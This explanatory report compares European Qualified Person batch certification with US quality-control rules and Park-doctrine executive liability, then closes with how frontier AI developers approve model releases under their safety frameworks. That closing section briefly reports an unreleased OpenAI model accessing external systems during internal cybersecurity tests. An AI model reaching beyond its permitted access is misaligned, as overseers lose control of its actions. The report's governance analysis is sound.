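Section 211.22 of the American GMP rules, *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (eCFR, 1978), requires every manufacturer of finished medicines to have a quality control unit. The unit has the authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging, labels, half-finished materials and finished medicines. It also approves or rejects the procedures and specifications that affect quality, and reviews production records for errors. If another company makes the medicine under contract, the unit must still approve or reject the result.

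Under the definitions, the "unit" can be a single person, as it may be in a small company. Staff need education, training and experience, "or any combination thereof", that enables them to do their jobs, but the rules do not require a particular degree or a minimum period of experience. The company does not have to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) who approves its batches. A manager with 20 years on the packing lines could move to an American factory's quality department and start approving batches once trained, while a strict European authority would reject the same manager for lack of laboratory experience.

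Section 211.22 gives the quality control unit its own authority but does not expressly make it independent of production. In guidance from 2006, the FDA says it normally expects the two to remain independent. In very limited circumstances one person may do both jobs, and the FDA then recommends that another qualified individual periodically review the quality work. The guidance is not binding, but it is somewhat stricter than the European position, which allows a head of production to serve as the QP.

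The unit must also have real authority. *Tasks of Quality Control Unit during Validations* describes a warning letter in which the FDA criticised a company because its unit was not ensuring that medicine production complied with GMP. The FDA expected written procedures showing that the unit had the authority to review and approve work that affects product quality. An inspector can therefore fault a company whose quality staff merely sign what production sends them, but the finding is against the company, not the staff.

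### One batch under both systems

Suppose a factory in Ohio makes the same blood-pressure tablet as the Irish factory, but for American pharmacies. The two factories work in much the same way until the last step. Both quarantine the packed tablets, test samples and check the batch record.

In Ireland, the file then goes to the QP, who certifies the batch in the register before the warehouse can release it. In Ohio, the eCFR's *Production record review* requires the quality control unit to review and approve all production and control records. An employee authorised by the company signs for the unit, and the tablets can leave. No person with a legal status of their own separately certifies the batch.

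The two factories would usually reach the same decision. If an operator in Ohio mixed the powder for 16 minutes instead of 20, the unit would have to investigate but could approve the batch if the evidence showed the tablets were sound. If the tablets contained 94.2 per cent of the labelled amount and the American approval also set a minimum of 95 per cent, the unit would have to reject them.

The systems differ more when a manager wants to overrule the refusal. The plant manager in Ohio cannot lawfully ship a batch that the unit has rejected, but the company can give the decision to someone else in the unit, or replace the unit's head, without notifying the FDA. The Irish company would need another eligible QP, and it would have to notify the regulator if it replaced the first one.

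Before the Ohio factory's tablets can be sold in Germany, a QP in the EU must certify each batch, even if the unit has already approved it. This still applies to the medicines, most of them, that an agreement between the EU and the United States has exempted from import tests since July 2019.

### Dotterweich and the drug wholesaler

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 prohibits sending adulterated or misbranded medicines across state lines. A misbranded medicine usually has false or inadequate labelling. An adulterated medicine may be impure, but a medicine also counts as adulterated if the company breached GMP in making it, even if every tablet is perfect. Shipping a batch that the quality control unit never reviewed can therefore be a crime.

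The Act punishes "any person" who commits or causes the violation. Joseph Dotterweich was president and general manager of the Buffalo Pharmacal Company, which bought medicines from manufacturers, repacked them under its own label and shipped them to other states. Prosecutors charged him and the company over two shipments of misbranded medicines and one of an adulterated medicine. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich on all three counts. The court fined him $500 on each count and gave him 60 days' probation.

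An appeals court overturned the conviction. The Act protects dealers who hold a signed guarantee from their supplier that the goods are lawful, and the judges thought only the company would normally hold one. They concluded that Congress had meant to punish only the company, unless it was just a front for its owner.

In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court restored the conviction by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that a company can act only through people, and that Congress had passed the 1938 Act to make the law tougher. Punishing only companies would turn fines into what a congressional committee had called a "license fee" for illegitimate business. The Court held that everyone with a responsible share in the shipment was guilty, whether or not they knew anything was wrong.

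The majority declined to say which employees had such a share because it thought any definition would be "too treacherous". It left the question to prosecutors' good sense, judges' guidance and juries' verdicts. A manager reading the judgment in 1943 could tell that ignorance was no defence, but not whether the law applied to someone of their rank.

### Park and the rats in the warehouse

The next major case was about food, but the same part of the Act covers medicines. John Park was chief executive of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the FDA wrote to him about signs of rodents in the Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 its inspectors spent 12 days at the Baltimore warehouse and found rat and mouse droppings, including some beside bales of jelly powder that a rodent had chewed. The FDA wrote to him again in January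 1972. When the inspectors returned in March, the warehouse was cleaner, but they still found contaminated food.

Acme pleaded guilty, while Park went to trial. He testified that he had assigned sanitation to dependable subordinates. After the second letter, he asked the company's legal vice president, who told him that the head of the Baltimore division was dealing with the problem. Park did not believe he could have done anything more constructive. But he accepted that sanitation was ultimately his responsibility, and that the trouble in Baltimore showed the system was not working perfectly. The jury convicted him on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

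The appeals court ordered a new trial, holding that the jury had to find some "wrongful action" by Park himself. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court reinstated the conviction by six votes to three and supplied the test missing from *Dotterweich*. The prosecution must show that the defendant's position gave them the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that they failed to do so. A job title alone isn't enough. The officer must look for violations and correct them, but their main duty is to set up measures that prevent them.

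An officer can argue in defence that they were powerless, because the Act does not require what is "objectively impossible". The officer must produce some evidence of this, but the prosecution must still prove beyond reasonable doubt that the officer had the power to act. The justices suggested that the defence might be narrow. They wrote that even if no senior executive could control daily conditions in 874 shops, a chief executive might still be able to deal with elementary hygiene in 16 warehouses.

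The first letter hurt Park's defence most, because from then on he had been warned. He still relied on the same arrangements after they failed in Philadelphia, and nearly the same people were responsible for sanitation in both cities. An executive who delegates a task has a better case if he has had no reason to doubt the people doing it.

Justice Stewart, in dissent, agreed that an officer could be guilty without knowing of the violation, but thought the jury should have had to find at least negligence. In his view, the trial judge had in effect told the jurors to find Park guilty if they thought he was guilty. Judges have argued ever since about whether the majority's test amounts to negligence or something stricter.

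### The penalties

A first violation of the Act without fraudulent intent is a misdemeanour, punishable by up to one year in prison. The maximum fine was $1,000 in 1975, but general federal law has since raised it to $100,000 for an individual, or $250,000 if the violation results in a death.

The offence becomes a felony, with up to three years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000, if the person intended to defraud or mislead. Intent to deceive either the FDA or consumers qualifies, according to the law blog Subject to Inquiry (2025). A second conviction under the Act is also a felony, even without such intent. An executive already convicted in a Park case could therefore commit a felony without knowing anything was wrong.

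Since 2012, anyone who knowingly and intentionally adulterates a medicine in a way likely to cause serious harm or death can face up to 20 years in prison. The offence does not cover medicines that count as adulterated only because the company breached GMP.

### Why the doctrine reaches chief executives

European law assigns the duty to certify to a particular post, and relies on general criminal law and any national rules on company officers to hold senior managers responsible. Under the American test, responsibility falls on the people who could have prevented the violation. In a large company, that often includes the chief executive, who can hire more quality staff, pay for a new production line or stop the old one.

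Suppose a QP warns that the factory needs a second specialist in sterile products, and the chief executive refuses to pay for one. If a contaminated batch later goes out, the QP is accountable for the certificate, but the 2001 Directive does not make the chief executive personally accountable for the refusal. In the United States, a prosecutor could argue that the chief executive failed to prevent the violation by refusing to pay for the specialist.

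The doctrine can also apply to the head of quality, because the majority in *Park* said that more than one person can be responsible. But a head of quality whose objections the chief executive had overruled could plausibly claim to have been powerless.

### The Purdue executives

The best-known medicine case under the doctrine was about marketing. Employees of the Purdue Frederick Company had fraudulently promoted the opioid painkiller OxyContin as less addictive and less open to abuse than other painkillers. In 2007 the company pleaded guilty to a felony and agreed to pay about $600 million in penalties, including about $160 million in restitution to government health agencies.

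Three executives, Michael Friedman, Paul Goldenheim and Howard Udell, pleaded guilty to the misdemeanour. They admitted that they had the authority to prevent or promptly correct the false claims, but not that they knew about them. Udell was the company's chief lawyer, so the doctrine is not limited to people who run factories. Each received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a $5,000 fine, and together they had to give up about $34.5 million in pay.

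The health department then excluded them from federal health programmes, which will not pay for anything an excluded person supplies. An excluded executive is close to unemployable in the pharmaceutical industry. The department first set the exclusion at 20 years, then reduced it to 15 because the three had helped law enforcement, and to 12 because it had no evidence that the false marketing had physically harmed patients.

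The executives argued that the department could not exclude them for a "misdemeanor relating to fraud" when nobody had proved that they intended fraud. In *Friedman v. Sebelius* (2012), the D.C. Circuit held that the exclusion was lawful because the facts behind the convictions involved fraud by the company. But the court told the department to reconsider the length of the exclusion. The normal period was three years, and the longest exclusion the department's appeals board had previously approved under the same provision was four years.

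Judge Williams, who disagreed about the law, objected that the department had never explained how closely a conviction had to relate to fraud. He thought this especially troubling when the penalty kept people out of the industry where they had spent their careers.

A lesser-known case is much closer to a QP's work. In 2011 Marc Hermelin, former chief executive of KV Pharmaceutical, pleaded guilty to two misdemeanours after the company sold oversized morphine tablets containing more of the drug than the label stated. He received 30 days in jail and had to pay $1.9 million. A European prosecutor investigating the same tablets would probably have started with the QP who certified them.

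### Prison for the egg producers

Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with about five million laying hens, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. From 2006, tests found salmonella in the barns and hens increasingly often. The company tested its eggs only once before July 2010, when a new federal rule took effect. That summer its eggs made an estimated 56,000 people ill. Inspectors found rodents among the hens and manure piled to the rafters. Employees had also falsified records and bribed an official to release eggs he had held back.

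The company pleaded guilty to two felonies and a misdemeanour and paid $6.8 million in fines, according to the AVMA's *Egg executives exhaust appeals over prison sentences* (2017). The DeCosters pleaded guilty to misdemeanours as responsible corporate officers. Although the prosecution accepted that it had found no evidence that they knew the eggs were contaminated, the trial judge gave each three months in prison and a $100,000 fine.

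The DeCosters appealed, arguing that the Constitution does not allow prison for a crime that requires no guilty mind. The Eighth Circuit upheld their sentences by two votes to one in *United States v. DeCoster* (2016). Judge Murphy reasoned that the DeCosters were being punished for their own failure to prevent the outbreak, not for their employees' acts. Judge Gruender agreed with the result because he believed *Park* requires negligence, and the trial judge had found the DeCosters negligent. Judge Beam, dissenting, pointed out that neither Dotterweich nor Park had gone to prison. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2017.

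Shaun Thaxter, the former chief executive of the drug company Indivior, was also sentenced to prison. In October 2020 he received six months for one misdemeanour count over the marketing of Suboxone Film, an opioid-based treatment for addiction. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *CEO Sentenced to Six Months in Prison After Park Doctrine Plea* (2020) calls the Park doctrine "rarely used".

### Is it fair to punish someone who did not know?

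Justice Murphy objected in his *Dotterweich* dissent that "guilt is personal". The public takes a conviction to mean that someone has behaved badly, which is a false impression if a chief executive set up sensible checks and a dishonest employee got round them. The doctrine also gives prosecutors wide discretion over whom to charge, because dozens of people in a large company may have had some power to prevent a given violation.

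The courts' main reply is that somebody has to bear the risk, and patients cannot test their own tablets. The majority in *Dotterweich* admitted that the law could be hard on individuals, but thought Congress was entitled to place the burden on people who at least had the chance to find out what was wrong. In *Park*, the majority added that executives take these jobs voluntarily, and that the law excuses them if they could not have acted.

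This reply is convincing for people like Park and the DeCosters, who had already been warned, but weaker for an executive who had no warning and made reasonable checks. Requiring negligence, as Stewart and Gruender wanted, would protect that executive and would probably not have saved the DeCosters. In 1948 the Senate voted for a stricter requirement, which would have limited the offence to wilful or grossly negligent violations, but the final bill left the change out.

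The courts have also defended the doctrine by arguing that the penalties are small, which is hard to accept in the medicines industry. In *DeCoster*, Judge Murphy noted that the record showed no civil sanctions beyond the sentences. The Purdue executives did face a civil sanction, exclusion, which was far more damaging than their fines. The D.C. Circuit answered that exclusion is not a criminal punishment, and that the government may refuse to deal with executives who failed to prevent a fraud against it. Each argument works in its own case, but together they allow an executive's career to be ended by a conviction that required no proof that the executive knew of the violation.

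### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The US government now largely sides with the critics. On 9 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on regulatory crimes, *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations*, which calls the existing position "absurd and unjust". According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the order generally disfavours prosecutions for strict-liability offences, which need no proof of bad intent. It prioritises cases against people who knowingly break the rules and cause significant harm.

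The order changes how the government chooses its cases but leaves the Act and *Park* in force, so a later administration could return to the old policy. The National Law Review suggests that the order may weaken the doctrine but have less effect in highly regulated industries, where defendants know the law or a court will presume that they do. That seems right for a company that ignores an FDA warning letter. Knowledge of the rules is a weaker reason to prosecute an executive who did not know that the factory was breaking them.

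In June 2025 HHS, the FDA's parent department, followed with a notice on criminal referrals, which Reed Smith's *HHS announces policy on criminal referrals for regulatory violations* describes. In May 2026 HHS (2026) published the inventory of offences that the order required. It listed 14 for the FDA alone. Seven impose strict liability, and the other seven require either fraudulent intent or a second conviction. The department said it would prioritise intentional, knowing or wilful misconduct and consider alternatives to strict liability where appropriate.

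The government has also lost some of its specialists. The Justice Department closed its Consumer Protection Branch, which had coordinated cases under the Act, and moved most of the work to two other units. In its *FDA Enforcement Review* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray expects local federal prosecutors, who may know the Act less well, to handle more of the cases.

Prosecutions of individuals have continued, but the recent ones mostly rest on proof of intent. In 2025 three former executives of Magellan Diagnostics pleaded guilty after the company concealed a fault that made its blood-lead tests read too low. The former chief executive received a year of home detention and the former chief operating officer nine months. The former head of quality, who admitted making false statements to the FDA, received a year's probation. Johnson, in *United States v. Winslow*, presents the case as a sign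 that the government is still willing to rely on *Park*, but the chief executive and chief operating officer both admitted intent to defraud and mislead, so their convictions did not depend on that doctrine.

In the recent case closest to medicine quality, a New York jury in June 2025 convicted the former sales vice president of U.S. Compounding of conspiring to distribute adulterated and misbranded animal medicines with intent to defraud. The former finance chief and a sales manager then pleaded guilty to the same charge. None of the three ran the quality department, which shows that American prosecutors can charge people other than the head of quality.

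In the latest case, prosecutors announced on 3 December 2026 that Gary Becker, who owned and operated ScriptSourcing in Florida, had pleaded guilty in October to causing shipments of misbranded medicines (Department of Justice, *ScriptSourcing and CEO Plead Guilty, Others Indicted*, 2026). Prosecutors may have little need to base a case on an owner's position alone when the owner runs the business personally.

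### The two systems compared

| | European QP | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | The QP who certifies, in addition to the company and anyone whom national law covers | The company and any officer who had the power to prevent or correct the violation |
| When responsibility attaches | At certification, before the sale | The duty is continuous, but criminal liability needs a violation |
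| Proof of fault | Usually intent or negligence for a crime; a breach of duty may be enough for discipline | No proof of knowledge or intent for a misdemeanour; judges disagree about negligence |
| Power to stop a release | The QP refuses, and only another QP can certify | The quality control unit rejects the batch, and the company chooses who works there |
| Likely effect on behaviour | A qualified person has a personal reason to check each batch | Senior managers have a personal reason to fund and supervise quality |

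Under the QP system, a QP decides whether to release each batch before anyone takes the medicine. The system's weakness is that the QP may have no control over the budget, staffing or equipment that determines batch quality. The QP can refuse bad batches but may be unable to make the company repair the machine that produces them.

The American system puts pressure on the people who can pay for the repair. In theory, it also gives chief executives a reason to ask about violations, because under *Park* ignorance is no defence to the misdemeanour. If the law punished only managers who knew about a violation, a chief executive would be safer not asking too many questions.

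The doctrine's effect depends on whether executives expect prosecutors to use it. In *The Responsible Corporate Officer Doctrine*, Bentivoglio, Bragg and colleagues (2018) describe the Justice Department's approach as cautious but still argue that officers need more legal protection. If prosecutors charge only people who knew about violations, a chief executive again has a reason not to ask about them, and the 2025 order probably strengthens that reason.

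A company that sells in both markets has to satisfy both systems. Exports also need QP certification, so the same employee at the Irish factory might certify a batch for Ohio as a QP and approve it as a member of the quality control unit.

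## What evidence shows about whether personal certification works

No published study seems to measure whether requiring a named certifier makes medicines safer. The best evidence would compare the change in defects after a country introduced QPs with the change over the same years in a similar country that did not. The next best evidence would be experiments on how QPs make decisions. Inspection findings show that factories with QPs still break the rules, but not whether they would break them more often without QPs. Recall totals are the easiest figures to find but the weakest evidence, because they include only bad batches that were released and leave out any that a QP stopped.

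### Recall counts

The EMA coordinates the response to defects in centrally authorised medicines, which have one marketing authorisation for the whole EU. According to the EMA's *Key figures in 2025*, the agency received 553 reports of suspected defects in 2025, the most in recent years. It confirmed 167 defects, and companies recalled batches of 11 medicines. From 2021 to 2025 it confirmed 925 defects, and there were 50 recalls. Three of those recalls, all in 2021 or 2022, involved a serious or life-threatening risk.

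QPs had certified the recalled batches, so certification lets some defective medicine through. The causes of the 2025 recalls included packaging mix-ups and wrong or missing batch numbers, which a closer check might have caught. They also included failed laboratory tests, some of which may have taken place months after release, when the QP could no longer act on them. The EMA doesn't give the total number of batches sold, so no one can calculate a failure rate from its figures.

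The EMA's count of recalls leaves out medicines with national authorisations, which are most of the medicines in Europe. The EMA counted nine recalls in 2023, but Ireland alone had 59 recalls of human medicines and six of veterinary ones that year, according to the HPRA's *Annual report 2023*. Claims Journal (2026) reported that the consultancy Sedgwick counted 374 pharmaceutical recalls across Europe in 2025.

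In the United Kingdom, where EU law no longer applies, companies recalled 68 medicines from 2014 to 2016 and 172 from 2020 to 2022, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *UK medicine recalls increase by 153%*. British law required QPs in both periods, so the increase must have other causes. Lawyers at Arnold & Porter suggested disruption during the pandemic, inspectors catching up on delayed visits, and the discovery of cancer-causing impurities like the one in valsartan. The last two would raise recalls because people were finding more defects, even if factories weren't making more.

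American totals are just as unstable. FDA Law Blog's *OPQ's State of Pharmaceutical Quality Report Is a Data Bonanza* (2024) gives 912 recalled products for fiscal year 2022 and 674 for 2023. Contaminated eye medicines alone made up 17 per cent of the 2023 total. In calendar year 2025, the FDA classified 321 recall events covering 755 products, according to its *Office of Compliance Annual Report 2025* (2026).

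### Why EU and US recalls cannot be compared directly

Much of the gap between the EMA's 11 recalled medicines and the FDA's 755 recalled products comes from what each agency counts, so the figures don't show that Europe is almost 70 times safer. The FDA's figure isn't limited to one type of authorisation, and American law treats sunscreens and antiperspirants as medicines. Companies have recalled some of these because they contained benzene, which can cause cancer. In the EU, sunscreens and antiperspirants are normally cosmetics, so no QP certifies them and no medicines regulator counts their recalls.

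The agencies also learn about defects in different ways. American companies with approved medicines must report significant quality problems within three working days, or 45 calendar days for certain biological products. In the 2025 fiscal year, the FDA received 4,059 three-day reports and 12,276 voluntary quality complaints from patients, consumers and health professionals, according to its *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality*. A regulator that receives more reports and inspects more factories will probably order or prompt more recalls.

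Dividing recalls by the size of the market does not solve the problem. At the end of that fiscal year, the FDA's catalogue contained 18,815 approved applications and 141,664 listings for products sold without an approved application. The 755 recalled products equal about 4 per cent of the applications but only 0.5 per cent of the whole catalogue. Neither percentage measures the share of batches that were defective. The same difficulty arises with medical devices. The systematic review *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* includes a study that found similar numbers of recalls in Europe and the United States but different rates, because Europe had approved more devices.

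The two markets also share factories. India had about 21 per cent of the sites that made active substances for US-based applications in 2025, and Indian factories supply Europe too. Valsartan from one Chinese company led to recalls in both markets. American patients also take tablets made in Europe, which a QP has certified for export, so the United States isn't a clean example of a market without QPs.

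### What inspectors find

Redica, a company that sells inspection data, analysed the British regulator's findings for 2019. In 258 inspections, 88 per cent of them in the United Kingdom, inspectors recorded 137 critical and 1,999 major failings. Annex 16, which covers the QP's work, was the fourth most cited annex, but inspectors did not cite it for any critical failing.

This could mean QPs rarely make the worst mistakes, but 34 per cent of the critical failings concerned the quality system, which QPs depend on and should know well. If a QP certifies batches while that system is failing, an inspector may record only the system failure. The figures do show that factories with a QP can still have serious problems.

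In 2025, European inspectors issued 2,003 GMP certificates and seven statements of non-compliance to sites in the European Economic Area, and 135 certificates and four statements to sites in India. Non-compliance was proportionally more common in India, but inspectors choose which foreign factories to visit partly by risk. American factories, which do not need QPs for their home market, received 160 certificates and no statements of non-compliance.

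The FDA's own inspection results appear more favourable to QPs, but they are weak evidence. In the 2025 fiscal year, 21.6 per cent of 702 inspections in the United States found problems serious enough for regulatory action, compared with 10.7 per cent of 103 in Europe and 8.0 per cent of 163 in China, which also requires QPs. However, half the American sites in the FDA's catalogue make medical gases, and the FDA has traditionally announced many of its foreign inspections in advance. European factories were also less likely than average to get a completely clean result. The FDA was checking compliance with American rules, so it had no reason to examine the certification itself.

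### An experiment with Chinese QPs

The most direct study of QPs' decisions comes from China. In *Key person ethical decision-making and substandard drugs rejection intentions*, Ren, Wang and Sun (2020) gave 204 QPs two imaginary cases in which the medicine had passed its tests and the company urgently needed to deliver it. In the serious case, staff had mixed the batch in equipment whose process was still under study, then fabricated the records. In the minor case, the company had used a new machine before it finished checking that the machine worked properly.

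The QPs rated their intention to reject each batch on a seven-point scale, averaging 6.11 in the serious case and 5.62 in the minor one. A QP is supposed to take the size of the risk into account, so the lower score for the minor case isn't necessarily a failing. But the checks on the new machine were unfinished, regardless of the rush order.

Ren and colleagues measured what QPs said they would do in an anonymous online questionnaire, so their data don't establish their conclusion that QPs release more substandard medicines when the deviation is minor. Rejecting an imaginary batch is easier than telling a real employer that its only order in months will be late. Everyone in the sample was a QP, so the study also can't show whether quality managers without the title would have answered differently.

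### How certification is supposed to help

It is plausible that fear of punishment makes QPs more careful, as supporters of the role argue, but few penalties are publicly known, and nobody has shown that QPs who face harsher laws certify fewer bad batches. Studies of a similar idea in company auditing are better designed. Carcello and Li (2013) found signs of better audits, along with higher fees, after a British rule made the partner in charge of an audit sign the report by name. Cunningham and colleagues (2019) found no consistent improvement after an American rule made firms disclose the partner's name. Signing may matter more than being named, or the British improvement may have had another cause.

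A named QP also gives regulators someone to call, which was Renger and Schmidt's main argument for the role. This must sometimes save time, but there seems to be no study of whether it speeds up recalls. The American reporting rules suggest that regulators can also get information promptly from a company that has no personal certifier.

The QP's power to stop a batch is the easiest mechanism to defend. An American quality control unit has that power too, but a QP is harder to overrule, which matters most where the quality staff are weak. Of nearly 10,000 applications and supplements from 2024 and 2025 that required a factory assessment, the FDA held up 12 per cent over problems at a factory. One leading problem was that companies had not written down the quality control unit's responsibilities or did not follow them. The American evidence is an argument for the QP role, but it does not prove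 that the role works, because the British findings show that quality systems also fail at factories with QPs.

The last claim is that QPs refuse bad batches because they see themselves as professionals and not just employees. Ren and colleagues found that QPs who identified more strongly with their profession were more inclined to reject both batches, with correlations of 0.35 and 0.32. Commitment to the employer was also linked to rejection, so loyalty to a company doesn't necessarily make a QP more willing to sign. These are only correlations, and conscientious people may both value the profession and reject doubtful batches, in which case strengthening professional identity would not change anyone's decision.

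### Costs and criticisms

Certification can delay deliveries, especially if the only QP is ill or has several other batches to review. No regulator seems to publish how long finished medicines wait for a signature. Defenders can fairly reply that many such delays are useful, because the QP is waiting for a test result or for an investigation to finish. A delay is harder to justify when the file is complete and the company has not hired enough QPs. Small companies and makers of specialised products are the most likely to face this kind of delay.

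Critics also object that the blame falls on a middle manager who signs for the batch but does not control the budget. Defenders answer that the company remains liable and that the power to refuse certification gives the QP influence over spending. This answer is much more convincing for a QP on the management team than for a contractor.

A more basic criticism is that certification cannot detect some defects. Nobody tests for unexpected impurities, as the valsartan case showed, and a QP who relies on records can miss falsification. China had required QPs for years when its authorities found, in July 2018, that the vaccine maker Changchun Changsheng had changed batch numbers and production dates and falsified the manufacturing records of its rabies vaccine.

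Defenders of the QP can reply that no single safeguard would catch everything, and that government inspectors visit too rarely to replace it. China has about 7,000 registered medicine manufacturers, but its regulator carried out only 234 on-site manufacturing inspections in 2018. Someone inside the factory has to check the batches between visits. This is a good argument for internal control, but the American system also provides internal control, without a QP.

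### Countries outside the EU

In 2010 Renger and Schmidt wrote that the QP did not exist outside the EU. China introduced a different form of the role in 2011. Chinese QPs must be full-time employees, not contractors. Each company chooses its own QPs, usually only one or two, and files their names with the regulator.

The United Kingdom and Israel also have QPs. The World Health Organization's GMP guidelines describe a similar "authorized person", as *Current GMP standards for the production of vaccines and antibodies* notes.

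The role has also spread through the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an informal group of medicines regulators that had 54 members in 2021. That year it consulted them on adopting Annex 16 with "Authorised Person" in place of "Qualified Person", according to *Will the EU Concept of a Qualified Person spread the World?*. The PIC/S version took effect in February 2022, but the scheme is not binding, so each country decides whether to put it into law.

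The United States belongs to PIC/S but leaves release to the company's quality control unit. Canada falls between the US and European approaches, because its regulations require the person in charge of quality control to approve each batch. Adoption by other countries is weak evidence that QPs improve safety, since a government may copy European rules mainly to help its manufacturers export.

### What a better test would involve

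Comparing countries that adopt the role at different times could provide a better test. Researchers would need to count defects the same way for several years before and after each change, and compare the results with countries that had not yet changed their rules. They would also have to separate the QP's effect from the effects of other reforms. China introduced QPs in 2011 along with compulsory quality control systems, so a fall in defects afterwards could not be credited to QPs alone.

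The study would have to be large because serious defects are rare. If one batch in 1,000 had a serious defect without QPs, and certification halved that rate, researchers would need about 47,000 batches in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. At 200 batches a year, the Irish tablet factory would take 235 years to make enough for one group.

Laboratories could avoid differences in reporting by buying the same types of medicine in each country and testing them. The FDA recently did this on a small scale, testing more than 160 cough, cold and allergy products from 120 sites for two toxic solvents. No product exceeded the safety limit. The EMA has a sampling programme for centrally authorised medicines. Joint tests would give comparable figures but miss faults that show up only in the factory's records.

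In a smaller experiment, researchers could test the review itself by planting errors in copies of old batch records and giving them to QPs and to equally experienced quality staff who don't certify batches. Companies could also ask their quality staff to record a decision before the file goes to the QP. The most direct evidence of what the QP adds would be the batches that the staff would have released but the QP refused, along with the reasons.

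## Who approves the release of a frontier AI model today

The companies that develop frontier AI models decide for themselves when to release them. No EU or US law seems to require a named person to certify a model before release, the way a QP certifies a batch of medicine. The largest developers have published safety frameworks, which set out their own rules for testing models and deciding whether to deploy them. Laws in the EU and three US states also impose duties on the companies.

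### Anthropic

At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and whether deployment should go ahead. Their roles are set out in the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. The officer is a member of staff who also reviews major contracts, interprets the policy in doubtful cases and oversees how the company carries it out.

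This officer is probably the nearest thing to a QP at a frontier AI company. But the policy sets no qualifications for the post, and Anthropic doesn't have to tell a regulator when it replaces the officer. The policy also doesn't cover what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. In October 2024 the company gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder. A co-founder has a financial interest in the company's sales, as does the pharmacist who certifies her own factory's eye drops.

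The main evidence is a Risk Report, which the company's specialists draft. It covers what the models can do, how they behave in tests, which safeguards are in place and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft, and the two decision-makers receive their comments along with the report.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each new model. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It can therefore release a modest upgrade largely on the basis of an earlier report. The equivalent in medicine manufacturing would be reviewing the process a few times a year instead of certifying every batch.

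The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve a Risk Report only if "marginal risk" plays a major role in the case for going ahead. The marginal risk argument is that AI companies together are creating a high level of risk, but Anthropic's models add relatively little to it.

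That argument was harder to make under Anthropic's first policy, which committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company gave up that unconditional promise in February 2026, because a pause by one careful developer might leave the least careful ones to set the pace. The extra approval now applies when the company is likely to be most tempted to continue.

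The company can also change its own rules with the board's approval. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late, and it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work (Anthropic, 2026). The change may have been sensible, but a medicines manufacturer that wanted to relax an authorised testing schedule would have had to ask the regulator for a variation.

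### OpenAI

At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, the chief executive or a person they designate makes the final decision to deploy a model and accepts any remaining risk. This rule is in the second version of the company's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025.

A Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence first. It receives a Capabilities Report with the results of automated tests, and can ask for deeper investigation, including tests by outside experts. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, the group also receives a Safeguards Report, which describes how the model could cause severe harm, how well the protections work and what risk remains. The group then recommends deployment, more testing or stronger safeguards.

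The group can only advise. It has no veto, and the chief executive may reject its objections. Under the framework, it cannot "filibuster". The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and can decide without it.

OpenAI's board can reverse the chief executive's decision. OpenAI (2025) said in a statement for the Paris AI summit that the board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. Delaware's attorney general accepted the company's restructuring in October 2025 on terms that let the committee halt a release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. A release goes ahead unless the committee intervenes, whereas a medicine batch cannot be released until a QP signs.

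Events in 2026 tested these rules. In August, an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cybersecurity tests. OpenAI then paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a training stage in which a model learns from rewards, and began preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and no person guiding each step, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them.

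Under the 2025 framework, a model at the Critical level needs adequate safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published later that month, went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The August incident suggests that an AI model, unlike a tablet in quarantine, can cause trouble before anyone has approved its release.

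The people who gather the evidence also depend on the company. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. According to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*), OpenAI says the team still exists. Whichever account is right, the company can reorganise these staff when it likes.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind relies on committees to approve releases. The third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. When a model reaches one, staff prepare safeguards and a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must find the case adequate before the model's general release.

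The previous version, from February 2025, gave three examples of such bodies: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Safety Compliance Council. It did not specify which one would decide in a particular case, so a regulator with questions about a release would not know from it whom to contact.

None of the three companies' frameworks requires the people who approve a release to sign a statement assuring a public authority that the model complies. Anthropic's comes closest because it names two posts whose holders must both approve.

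### What state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets developers release frontier models without the state's permission. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model. The framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

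Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from the company. The law does not require an individual to certify a model, and it contains no penalty for executives personally.

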